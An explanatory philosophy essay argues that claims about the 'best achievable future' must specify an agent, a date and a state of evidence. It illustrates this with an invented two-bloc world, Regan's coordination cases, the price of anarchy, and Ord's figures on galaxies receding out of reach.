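# The Best Achievable Future: Achievable From When, by Whom and Given What Knowledge

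## What a best achievable future is and what a statement of it must specify

The best achievable future of a civilization is the best future that the civilization, or some person or group within it, could have brought about. People who write about the long-term future compare how things went, or how they expect things to go, with this best future, and they often give the result as a fraction, as in "We achieved 30% of what was possible." Unlike the capacity of a reservoir, what was possible for a civilization depends on when one starts counting, whose powers one has in mind and how much one supposes those people to have known. The sentence therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies a date, an agent and a state of knowledge, and two people who assume different ones can disagree about the percentage while agreeing on every fact of the history.

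Many arguments depend on such fractions. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, in *are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes his explanation that this potential is a matter of what humanity can achieve through everyone's combined actions. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, gave an older definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) point out in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that under Bostrom's definition we compare ourselves with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so missing out on something extremely good is already a catastrophe.

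Researchers also compare the futures of surviving civilizations with the best they could achieve. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) expects a surviving humanity to end up with a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones, and concludes that improving such futures is about as pressing as securing survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, examines the idea that any civilization good enough to reach 1% of possible value would go on to reach 90%. All of these claims express value as a fraction of the value of a best future that nobody has observed.

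### Value, probability and policy

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use gambles to define a numerical scale of value for whole futures, with human extinction at 0. If the best future on the scale is worth 100, then a future worth 30 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of that best future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future worth 30 could be wonderful by any ordinary standard and still be worse than an even gamble between the best future and extinction. Some moral views yield no such scale, for instance because they hold that certain pairs of futures are incomparable, and on those views a future's value can't be expressed as a percentage of the best future's value.

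A percentage of possible value depends on where the zero is set. Adding 50 to every value leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, but a future that scored 30 out of 100, or 30%, now scores 80 out of 150, or 53%. The percentage therefore has to be a percentage of a distance between two values, in this case the distance up from extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) similarly treats the value of humanity's future as the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference between two values, fractions of it don't depend on where the zero is set.

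People who have to act do not know which future will follow, so they need probabilities as well as values. The expected value of a course of action is the average of the values of the futures it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. If a course has one chance in four of leading to a future worth 80, and otherwise leads to one worth 20, its expected value is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35. A civilization that takes this course will get a future worth either 80 or 20, never 35, and this matters when comparing an actual outcome with an expected one.

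Agents also act more than once, and the value of an early step usually depends on the steps after it. It is therefore natural to evaluate a policy, which is a complete plan with an instruction for every situation the agent may meet. For example, "Wait ten years, then adopt the first proposal unless the evidence has turned against it" is part of a policy.

With these pieces one can define the benchmark, which is the value of the best achievable future. Write *a* for the agent, *t* for the date and *e* for the evidence. Then

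B(a, t, e) = the maximum, over policies π open to *a* from *t* onward, of Σ P(f | π, e) × v(f)

where the sum runs over possible futures *f*, v(f) is the value of a future, and P(f | π, e) is the probability, on evidence *e*, that *f* comes about if the agent follows π. If *e* includes everything that later came to light, down to which plans would have worked, the probabilities all go to 0 or 1 and the formula returns the value of the best future the agent could in fact have reached. The shortfall is the benchmark minus the value of the future under assessment. An outcome worth 30 against a benchmark of 100 has a shortfall of 70 points, or 70%.

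Outcomes can also be measured against baselines other than the best one could have done. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares actions with a baseline in which one merely wastes the time or money under one's control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses the limitations of best-case and worst-case performance as reference values and instead uses the value that results when an environment begins in its contemporary state and nobody deploys the agent in question. An outcome can be well above such a baseline and still fall far short of the best achievable, so the two comparisons measure different things. Other reference values still need indices, the particulars that a benchmark is relative to. The no-deployment baseline, for example, must specify the date of "the contemporary state" and which agent is not deployed.

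### A world with two blocs

Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. At stage 1, a world either settles its institutions early or keeps its options open. If it settles early, its future is worth 40 if people run the settled institutions well and 30 if they run them as one would expect. If it keeps its options open, the outcome depends on two blocs, A and B, each of which backs either plan X or plan Y. One plan is right, but neither bloc knows which. On the evidence they have, there is a 60% chance that it is X and a 40% chance that it is Y.

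| Choice at stage 1 | What happens afterwards | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Settle early | People run the institutions well | 40 |
| Settle early | People run them as one would expect | 30 |
| Keep options open | Both blocs back the right plan | 100 |
| Keep options open | Both blocs back the wrong plan | 20 |
| Keep options open | One bloc backs X and the other Y | 0 |

A split is as bad as extinction, so it is worse for the blocs to disagree than to make the same mistake. Keeping options open can lead to either the best or the worst future in the table.

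In the actual history the world settles early and gets 30.

This world scores 30%, 44%, 58% or 75%, depending on the date from which we count, the agent whose options we count, and the knowledge we allow that agent. All four scores are correct, and people who give different ones can agree on the whole table and the 60–40 odds. The shortfall ranges from 70 points on the most severe reckoning to 10 on the mildest. A historian who used the first figure would probably write about a wasted opportunity, while one who used the last might describe fairly competent management of limited options.

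### A sentence with three blanks

The remedy is to say what the 30% is a percentage of. Any stated benchmark should fill in this form:

*the best future that [agent] could bring about from [date], judged on [evidence]*

For the invented world, one might write "the best future that A and B together could bring about from stage 1, judged on the evidence they had at stage 1". Replacing "A and B together" with bloc A alone, or moving the date to just after the settlement, gives a different benchmark, which may well have a different value.

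Political philosophers have already encountered the first two blanks in debates about which proposals are feasible. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, starts from the common idea that an outcome is feasible if it can be brought about, and then asks by whom. One worker cannot pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad, but a fruit-pickers' union can, so the definition has to specify an agent, individual or collective. It also has to specify a period. Australians who have not registered to vote, but could do so through an online form, cannot vote this minute, yet it would be odd to call their voting in the coming election infeasible. The resulting definition is that an outcome is feasible when some agent has, within the relevant period, an action with a positive probability of bringing it about.

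That test is very easy to pass, so Lawford-Smith thinks it is of little use in politics. The graded version is more useful. It measures how probable the outcome is, given the best action available to any agent. The benchmark is similarly graded, since it weights each future by its probability under the policy rather than classing it as achievable or not.

An outcome can be within one agent's reach and out of another's. Lawford-Smith gives the example of emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift those restrictions first and will not do so any time soon. The two verdicts differ because, when we ask what an agent can do, we suppose that this agent tries and treat everyone else's willingness as part of the circumstances. In the case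 of the two blocs, B's choice of plan is therefore something to decide if the agent is A and B together, but something to predict if the agent is A alone.

The word "could" in the form raises its own difficulties. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, surveys accounts that explain feasibility by cost, by probability and by possibility, and finds problems with each. An act can be feasible even when it is very improbable. Australia could invade Tuvalu, for example, though it is virtually certain not to. The usual fix is to ask how likely the agent would be to succeed if it tried. Southwood objects with a case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish. Phelps would easily save a drowning man if he tried, but he is incapable of trying because there are jellyfish in the water. Many people hesitate to say that the rescue is feasible for him, though some, including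 Lawford-Smith, would say it is.

The formula for the benchmark is in line with the repair, because it assumes that the agent follows the policy and evaluates what results. It therefore counts policies as available to a civilization even if its members might never be able to bring themselves to adopt them. This seems harmless if the benchmark is meant to measure what was achievable, but less so if it is meant to measure blame.

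Southwood notes that existing accounts of feasibility presuppose an agent, while many of the groups that matter in politics are not agents. Lawford-Smith counts a collection of people as an agent only if they have a procedure for deciding and acting as a group. Humanity as a whole barely has such a procedure, so writing "humanity" in the first blank assumes a degree of coordination that would itself be a large achievement.

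The evidence blank is needed because every probability is relative to some basis. Greaves explains this for one natural choice, the probabilities that a body of evidence supports. Because evidence accumulates over time and differs between people, each evaluator has a separate set of these probabilities at each time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say instead that they mean objective probabilities. Either choice can work, but someone who makes neither leaves expected value undefined.

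The date in the form is the moment from which the agent can act. The evidence may be what people had at that moment or what they learned a century later, so it has a date too, and the two dates are easily confused. "What could they have done from stage 1, given what we now know?" is a good question, but it is different from "what should they have tried at stage 1?"

Published statements seldom specify all three of date, agent and knowledge. Ord's explanation of potential specifies an agent, humanity with everyone's actions combined, but it doesn't specify a date or whose evidence should be used to judge what those combined actions would achieve.

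## Choosing the date from which futures count as achievable

The two-bloc world ended up with a future worth 30. Just before it settled its institutions, the blocs could have kept their options open and backed plan X together, which on their evidence was worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The world got 44% of what was achievable from that date. Just after the settlement, the best anyone could still do was to run the institutions well, for a future worth 40, so the world got 75% of what was achievable from then. Moving the date past this single decision reduces the shortfall from 38 points to 10.

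The way to choose between the two dates is to settle which question one is asking.

### Matching the date to the purpose

Someone deciding what to do next should count only the futures achievable from now. A planner in the settled world can no longer keep options open at stage 1. If the settlement can be undone, undoing it is one of the planner's present options, so a benchmark dated to the present already covers it. The planner can therefore still try to repair past damage, but should value the repair at what it would achieve from now on.

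An out-of-date benchmark is sometimes harmless. Running the institutions well leaves the world 28 points short of 68, and running them as one would expect leaves it 38 short. Measured against 40, the shortfalls are 0 and 10. The gap between the two options is 10 points either way, because changing the benchmark changes both shortfalls by the same amount. The benchmark becomes harmful when people treat it as a target. Suppose the planner in this invented example could abandon the settlement, with a one in four chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise extinction. That gamble has an expected value of 25, well below the 40 that good management would achieve. A planner determined to get back to 68 will take it anyway, because no other option could reach 68.

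Past losses, such as the 28 points lost at the settlement, matter to planning only as evidence. If the world settled early because its leaders ignored warnings, the planner learns something about how those leaders are likely to run the institutions, and should adjust the probabilities.

To appraise a decision, one needs to use the last moment at which all the options under appraisal were open. A later date excludes the rejected option from the comparison, while a much earlier one makes the score also reflect other choices people made in between. The date also depends on whom one is appraising. Officials who took over the institutions after the settlement could have achieved 40 but achieved 30, and it would be unfair to mark them down for a settlement they inherited.

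To judge a whole history, we should use an early date, before the choices that shaped it. In the example, stage 1 is both the start of the history and the point just before its main decision, but in a real history these could be centuries apart.

Changing the date should change which futures count as open, but not the period over which we add up value. In a case from Greaves, a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people in the 21st century who live in unmitigated torture, more of them than the expected number of people from the year 2200 onwards. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. If we add up value from the 2020s, a large fraction of what we could have expected is lost forever, but this loss doesn't appear in the sum if we start in 2200. A historian who started in 2200 would therefore leave out the worst thing that ever happened, though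 a planner in 2200 can use either sum because no plan can alter the earlier suffering.

### Potential as the best future still possible

One way of speaking about humanity's prospects implicitly refers to the present date. Ord deliberately leaves the exact meaning of "potential" open in *The Precipice* (2020), but Greaves takes up a suggestion from a note in that book that humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible.

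On this reading, potential can fall but never rise. A future that was impossible earlier presumably can't become possible later, but possible futures seem to become impossible all the time. In Greaves's example, you decide not to go to a party and perhaps permanently lose the future in which you spend your life with the soulmate you would have met there. A civilization can at best keep its potential constant. An existential catastrophe would be an event that drastically lowers the value of the best case. In the two-bloc world, potential is 100 at stage 1 and 40 after the settlement. This reading ignores the odds, so the figure of 68 never appears. A benchmark that weights futures by probability, by contrast, can rise. If the world keeps its options open and then discovers that X is the right plan, the value of the best policy goes from 68 to 100.

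On a related reading, potential is the whole set of futures that remain open. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, points out that this set includes dystopias, so extinction would be bad partly because it deprives us of futures full of suffering. Maheshwari suggests restricting the set to good futures, and considering only the best future in the set also avoids this implication. Maheshwari also raises a harder question, how and when anyone could establish that humanity has fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't already done so. The best-still-possible reading gives little help, because it lets a civilization check at any date whether it has lost anything so far, but having lost nothing doesn't show that it has achieved anything.

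The more serious objection is that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. After the party you might still meet the same person some other way. Even after human extinction, Greaves observes, a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom. This is absurdly improbable, but the definition requires only possibility. Potential would therefore stay the same whatever happened, even extinction, and in the two-bloc world it would still be 100 after the settlement.

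The obvious reply is that such a fluctuation is a "bare" possibility and that we should count only "live" ones. Greaves answers that this distinction would have to depend on how large the probabilities are, and that once they are back in the definition, it is more natural to use expected value. This answer is hard to rebut. One could set a threshold, say one in a thousand, but then a wonderful future would count in full if its probability were just above the threshold and for nothing if it were just below. With that threshold, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would not reduce potential at all. The benchmark needs no threshold, because a miraculous recovery adds almost nothing to an expected value.

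### Galaxies moving out of reach

Cosmology provides a case where the range of achievable futures narrows at a known rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. The space between groups of galaxies that gravity does not hold together is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Light leaving Earth today therefore makes slower and slower progress relative to the galaxies, and it will never reach those now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies.

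A signal that leaves next year will have a slightly nearer limit. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies slip out of reach. Ord calculates what a civilization would lose by putting off its departure:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
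| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

Each second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach. Ord credits Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) with a vivid statement of this point, though Bostrom's argument differs in detail. But the reachable volume shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion a year. A year's delay therefore makes up for the loss if it improves either the chance of surviving until departure or the quality of what the civilization achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Ord concludes that waiting even tens of millions of years may not matter much.

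These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy accelerates the universe's expansion. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which the standard model sets at −1. Ord reports that the best estimates were within about 10% of that. If the ratio were above −1/3, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart even atoms, and a civilization might have far less time. Travel speed has less effect on the percentage lost to delay. Ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can, but a given delay would put nearly the same percentage of it out of reach.

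A 2% loss of galaxies is a 2% loss of value only if value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled. Nor does the benchmark fall just because a year passes, since people cannot build intergalactic spacecraft now. The best policy open to them already involves setting out at some later date, so its result never included the galaxies that will be out of reach by then. The benchmark does fall with each year that the departure is delayed beyond that date.

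### How things stood, how they would have gone, how they could have gone

Philosophers who write about harm face a related choice, because to say that an act left someone worse off, they need a baseline for comparison. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman considers a patient whose disease is making them feel worse and worse. A doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In numbers invented for this report, the patient's well-being was 60 before the treatment and is 40 after it. It would have been 20 without treatment and 50 with a better drug that the doctor had available.

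Whether the treatment left the patient worse off depends on what we compare the outcome with. The patient is 20 worse off than before the treatment, 20 better off than they would have been without it, and 10 worse off than if the doctor had done the best they could.

Immerman rejects the comparison with the earlier state because it blames the treatment for the effects of the disease. A good baseline holds outside factors constant, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones. But Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the before-and-after comparison against the usual counterexamples and finds it more plausible than the counterfactual one. Still, Immerman's objection seems decisive for assessing civilizations, because the reachable universe is smaller now than it was last year and no government is to blame for that.

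Comparing an act with what would otherwise have happened can make a harm count as a benefit. Immerman retells a case in which a man with a violent temper chokes someone who has annoyed him, but would have dismembered the victim if he had not been taking anger-management classes. Immerman would instead compare the choking with the man's doing nothing to the victim. A history that compares decisions with what would otherwise have happened has the same problem, since leaders who were about to do something dreadful would get credit for any lesser disaster they chose instead.

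The comparison with the best option avoids this but sets a high standard. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses a case from Alastair Norcross. A scientist has a hundred buttons that control a victim's pain. Button 0 causes none, each higher number causes more, and 99 causes almost the maximum. If nobody presses anything, the victim gets the maximum. A visitor who could press any button presses 99. Norcross says that she harms the victim, because the victim need not have suffered at all. Eggleston replies that pressing 0 would have been far better, and that only a monster would choose 99, but that pressing 99 still does the victim a slight good, so the visitor fails to do the best thing without doing harm.

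Eggleston seems right about this, and likewise a shortfall from the best achievable future is not by itself a harm and may not be anyone's fault. The buttons also help explain how the choice of date affects the benchmark. Adding worse buttons doesn't change the best option, but adding a better one increases the shortfall even though the visitor acts as before. If we judge in hindsight, moving the date back adds options and removes none, so the benchmark can only rise or stay the same.

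The date just before the decision is used to identify which options were open. Using it doesn't commit us to a before-and-after comparison, which would measure the outcome against the conditions people were living in at that time, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Is any past date arbitrary?

If we may go back to stage 1, a critic will ask why we shouldn't go back to the origin of life, or further. A light signal leaving our location at the Big Bang could eventually have reached galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away, and Ord calculates that the affectable volume has since shrunk to about 2% of what it was. If value is proportional to volume, a civilization that settled every galaxy now within reach would have achieved 100% of what was possible from today but about 2% of what was possible from the Big Bang.

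Ord sets the larger region aside as "less interesting given that the relevant time has already passed." But that reason applies equally to every blunder in history. A better reason is that a benchmark needs an agent, and there was none at the Big Bang or at the origin of life. Whichever agent we choose, we cannot choose a date before they were able to act.

This still leaves a long stretch of history to choose from. It would be hard to start from humanity's youth, because we could not tell which dates belonged to it until humanity's history was over. Ord compares our species to a person at the beginning of life, but the philosopher James Lenman, as Maheshwari reports, has doubts about that comparison. Today is humanity's childhood if our species lasts another million years, but its old age if we die out tomorrow.

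A more promising reply is that the question being asked fixes the date. "Was it a mistake to settle early?" is about a past decision, while "What should we do?" is about the present. Norcross similarly holds that whether it is true to say that something harmed a person depends on the conversation. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate, but without a will he would have inherited all of it. It is true to say that the will harmed him if the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and true to say that it benefited him if the conversation is about how undutiful a son he has been and how he deserves nothing.

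Eggleston finds this hard to accept. A speaker could truly call an act a harming on Monday and truly deny that it was one on Tuesday. A listener who knew everything about the act and its effects would still have to learn about Monday's conversation to know what Monday's claim meant. Ordinary speakers know that "here" shifts with context, but they do not seem to think that "harm" does.

These objections count against "We achieved 30% of what was possible", where the listener has to guess the date from the context. They have much less force once the speaker states the date. The same person can then say both that the two-bloc world got 75% of what was achievable after the settlement and that it got 44% of what was achievable before it. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argues, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, that the difficulties of specifying Norcross's "appropriate alternative"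 go away if one drops the claim that some alternative is the appropriate one.

When a question isn't about a particular decision, as with "How well has humanity done?", people can still pick an early date to get a damning answer or a late one to get a comforting answer. A fair answer gives scores from several dates. If the scores differ widely, the periods in which the benchmark drops are a good place to look for what went wrong.

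### Signs of a wrong date

When the date is set too early for a choice being made now, people talk of getting back to where they should have been, and they favour long shots that no one starting afresh would take. They may also neglect what is still achievable. Running the institutions well instead of badly is worth 10 points, which looks minor as 15% of the 68 that is no longer achievable but more pressing as 25% of the 40 that still is. A simple check is to imagine a second world that has the same options and prospects but got there through bad luck instead of a blunder. If the advice for the two worlds differs, a past loss has affected the calculation.

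If the date is set after a blunder, the appraisal won't count the blunder as a loss, because the futures it ruled out are no longer achievable. Greaves describes a version of this problem for definitions of catastrophe that rely on an evaluator's evidence. Suppose that a permanent totalitarian regime took over in 2010 and that everyone has known it since. By 2023 the takeover is already part of the evidence, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower expectations, and the definition seems to imply that it was not a catastrophe. Greaves suggests making the verdict relative to a time, so that the takeover was a catastrophe relative to the probabilities that held before it occurred.

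We can check whether the date is too late to judge a decision by asking whether the score would have differed if the decision had gone the other way and led to a better future. A historian who always counts from just after the latest decision can never fault a decision. If the date comes after the last choice anyone makes, every civilization has a shortfall of zero, even one that has just destroyed itself.

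## Choosing whose abilities count: humanity together or a single actor

The figure of 68 for the two-bloc world assumes that A and B choose as a single actor, so neither is uncertain about what the other will do. But nobody in that world could choose for both blocs, and what A could achieve by its own choices depended on what B did.

One might think that this makes no difference as long as everyone means well, since a group whose members all do the best they can must surely do the best it can. The philosopher Donald Regan showed in 1980 that this is false, using a case small enough to check in full. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button that they can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The value of the result depends on both choices:

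| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes, so the total is 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, the total would have been 0, so he did the best he could given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. But if both had pushed, the total would have been 10. Each therefore achieved 100% of what was possible for him individually, while the pair achieved 60% of what was possible for them together.

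This holds even if both want the total to be as high as possible and know everything in the table.

A common reaction is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. J. L. Mackie argued similarly that rational people of goodwill, who know this about each other, will pick the combination with the highest value. Regan granted that pushing is in some sense the obvious thing to do, but the principle "do the best you can, given what the other does" doesn't make it obvious. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, a Whiff who follows that principle won't push either. Appealing to their identical positions doesn't help in general. In another of Regan's cases, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The best result then requires one to push and the other not to, and their identical positions give them no basis for deciding who should push.

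Conversely, when a group achieves the best result open to it, each member is doing the best they can given what the others do. Otherwise, one of them could have produced a better result by acting differently, and the group's result would not have been the best available. A group's options also include everything that one member could do while the rest carry on as they would, so the group's benchmark is never lower than a member's.

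### What bloc A could have done

Suppose B has committed itself to plan Y but will accept whatever A proposes at stage 1. If A keeps the options open and backs X, the blocs split and the future is worth 0. If A backs Y instead, which is probably the wrong plan, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. Settling early yields at most 40, however well people run the institutions later. So A alone can expect at most 52.

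The actual outcome, 30, is 44% of the 68 that the blocs could have expected together and 58% of the 52 that A could have expected alone. The world fell 38 points short of 68. A could have made up 22 of those points alone, but not the other 16 as long as B kept to plan Y.

A has to treat B's attachment to plan Y as fixed, but B could have given it up. Suppose A would have responded by keeping the options open and backing X. Then B alone could have brought about the 68-point outcome, so B's shortfall is the full 38 points. Adding A's shortfall of 22 gives 60, although the world lost only 38. The sum is larger because an individual shortfall measures how much better things would have gone if one actor had acted differently, and the same lost points can depend on several actors.

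An actor deciding whether to join a group effort does better to compare the total value if he joins with the total if he doesn't. Some people would rather divide a joint result among those who contributed to it, as Peter Singer has suggested, but Regan shows why an actor shouldn't plan that way. Suppose a benefit worth 50 requires sixty participants, fifty-nine people have joined, and Jones could instead produce 1 unit of value by himself. An equal share of the credit, one-sixtieth of 50, is less than 1, so Jones would stay away and everyone would lose the 50. Now suppose the benefit is worth 110 and ninety-nine people have joined. Jones's share would be 1.1, so he would join an effort that doesn't need him.

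What A can achieve also depends on what it expects B to do and whether it can persuade B. If A thought B equally likely to back either plan, keeping options open and backing X would be worth 0.5 × 68 = 34, which is less than a well-run early settlement. Fear of a split could therefore make it reasonable for A to settle early, even though the two blocs could do far better together. If A had a one in four chance of persuading B to back X, and could otherwise still back Y, its benchmark would be 0.25 × 68 + 0.75 × 52 = 56.

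Regan's remedy is for each person first to find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then to play a part in the best plan for that group, given how people outside it will behave. Each possible group, from one actor up to everybody, therefore has its own benchmark. If B is unwilling to reconsider, A is the only member of the group and the benchmark is 52, compared with 68 if B is willing.

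### The price of anarchy

Game theorists have a standard measure of what a group loses by not coordinating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. Whiff and Poof are in one equilibrium when both push and in another when neither does. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the best outcome that a coordinated group could reach. They originally called the result the coordination ratio, but it is now better known by the name in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), the journal version of the paper: the price of anarchy. Where higher numbers are better,

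price of anarchy = value of the best coordinated outcome ÷ value of the worst equilibrium

When outcomes are costs, we invert the fraction so that the ratio is never below 1. If Whiff and Poof each choose whether to push without randomizing, their price of anarchy is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67.

The original example concerns network traffic. Two senders each have one unit of traffic to send over two identical links, and the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. A coordinator would give each sender a separate link, so each link would carry 1 unit. Without a coordinator, each sender might choose a link by tossing a coin. This is an equilibrium, because each sender is equally likely to be on either link and so the other gains nothing by abandoning the coin. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1. The busiest link therefore carries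 1.5 units on average, against 1 with a coordinator, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links it never exceeds 1.5, however many senders there are. With more links, the worst case grows slowly but without limit.

The loss from missing coordination is separate from the loss from missing information, and the two-bloc world has both. Even if the blocs agreed perfectly, they could expect only 68 out of a possible 100, because they don't know which plan is right. B's commitment to Y lowers this to 52.

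If both options stay open to the blocs, there is one equilibrium in which both back X, worth 68, and another in which both back Y, worth 52. The ratio between them is only about 1.3. If the blocs may choose at random, as the senders do, there is a worse equilibrium in which each backs X with a probability of about 43%. It is worth about 29.5, slightly less than the badly run settlement, and raises the ratio to 2.3. The outcome can be worse than any of these equilibria, because the blocs may split, which is worth 0. A split isn't an equilibrium, since either bloc could improve things by switching. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) warns that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the participants reach an equilibrium. Two blocs that can't talk to each other may not reach one.

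### Whether humanity can do anything

So far we have assumed that A and B together, or humanity, can do things. Some groups plainly can. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a suitably organised group, such as a company or a court, is itself an agent that acts on its own judgments and goals. Their best argument is that a group's judgments can't always be those of the majority of its members. Suppose a three-person committee asks whether a dam is unsafe, whether unsafe dams should close, and whether this dam should close. One member answers yes to all three. Another thinks the dam is unsafe but doesn't think unsafe dams should close, and the third thinks unsafe dams should close but that this one is safe. A majority then answers yes to each of the first two questions but no to the third. To be consistent, the committee has to depart from the majority on at least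 one question, so it needs a way of forming a view that isn't just a count of its members' views.

Humanity isn't organised in this way, but that leaves open whether a collection of people can have abilities without being an agent.

Lawford-Smith argues that an unorganized group lacks the kind of ability that duty requires. Someone locked in a bathroom has no duty to attend a demonstration, even though attending would break no law of physics. To have a duty to do something, one must be able to try, and be reasonably likely to succeed if one does. It is hard to say what trying would mean for a crowd with no way of making decisions. Lawford-Smith concludes that the German army could not have launched a coup to stop Hitler in 1940, because its soldiers had good reason to distrust one another and no effective way to coordinate.

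In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe replies that there is a second sense of "can", which applies to people in the plural. Several people can lift a heavy rock if each makes a certain effort, whether or not they form a collective agent. Wringe's most persuasive case is a sinking boat close to land. The crew could bring the non-swimmers ashore if all the strong swimmers jumped out, but one swimmer leaving would not be enough, and there is no time to organise. If the swimmers stay put and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say afterwards that they couldn't have prevented it. Likewise, if each German soldier had tried in the right way, together they might well have stopped Hitler. Anyone who still thinks that the soldiers had no duty to try can explain this by the danger or by their fear, without saying that they were unable.

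Philosophers who accept such abilities disagree about what it takes to have them. Felix Pinkert holds that a group is immediately able to do something together if exactly one pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it and each member believes that their own part is needed. An advantage of this view is that the members would know how to use the ability. Anne Schwenkenbecher instead requires that each member can do a part, that the parts are compatible and jointly produce the result, and that the members are in principle capable of combining them intentionally. She thinks that some unorganised groups have duties but that humanity doesn't, because its members can't coordinate in the right way.

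Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, objects that both accounts are too demanding. Humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable, and most of the ways of doing so involve people pursuing unrelated aims, such as going on holiday. For Collins, an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Humanity is therefore able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This won't happen only because people have no reason to take part, and Collins thinks it politically important not to mistake a lack of will for inability. Fifty random philosophers, however, are not able to all hit the bull's eye tonight, because even if they all threw and every dart landed there, it would be a fluke.

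Collins's account is the closest of these to what the benchmark needs. A policy for a group gives every member a part, and the formula gives the value of what would follow if they all played their parts. It gives flukes little weight because they are improbable. When we are only measuring, the dispute is mostly about the word "could". Lawford-Smith could accept the number 68 but deny that the blocs "could" have achieved it, and say instead that it is what they would have expected if they had acted together.

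The choice of whose abilities count matters more when we turn to duty. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (Wringe 2010) discusses the principle that only agents can bear moral obligations. Collins denies that only agents can have abilities but reaches a similar conclusion to the principle about obligations, at least for large groups. On this view, humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so, because obligations exist to guide decisions and humanity doesn't make any. If every human being decided to halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions, each under one person's control, and no further decision by humanity. If a giant loudspeaker told us all to halt climate change, nobody who heard it could act on the instruction as it stood. People can, however, have individual obligations that derive from the problem.

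The case for collective duty is that individual duties sometimes seem to come from a shared one. No swimmer on the boat can save anyone alone, so it is odd to explain why each should jump without mentioning what the swimmers together owe the non-swimmers. This seems right about the boat, where everyone can see what to do, but it is much less convincing about humanity. Collins allows that joint obligations are more plausible in small groups.

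A milder attitude may suit the larger scale. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no agent, individual or collective, was in a position to prevent, as long as they could have formed a suitable collective agent. In the two-bloc world, A might feel this kind of regret about the 16 points it couldn't have saved by itself, even though it has nothing to apologise for.

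### What one actor can do alone

A single actor's benchmark falls further below humanity's on some problems than on others. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell write that an individual company, foundation or country can do much about pandemics without anyone else's agreement. It can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, or subsidise the development of germ-killing lights. To reduce the risk of an AI takeover, it can invest heavily in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

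There seem to be fewer such openings for improving how well a surviving civilization does. The obvious steps on rights for AI systems, the governance of space, or collective decision-making require regulation, often international. An actor who wants these things has to convince others first, and some of them may have selfish reasons to refuse, for instance if they would lose by granting AI systems any rights.

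The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore larger for this second kind of work. A foundation can build a stockpile even if nobody else does anything, but it can't adopt rules for settling other star systems on humanity's behalf, however good they are. Its benchmark therefore weights the value of such rules by its chance of persuading the people who can adopt them, just as A's benchmark rose only from 52 to 56 when A had a one in four chance of persuading B.

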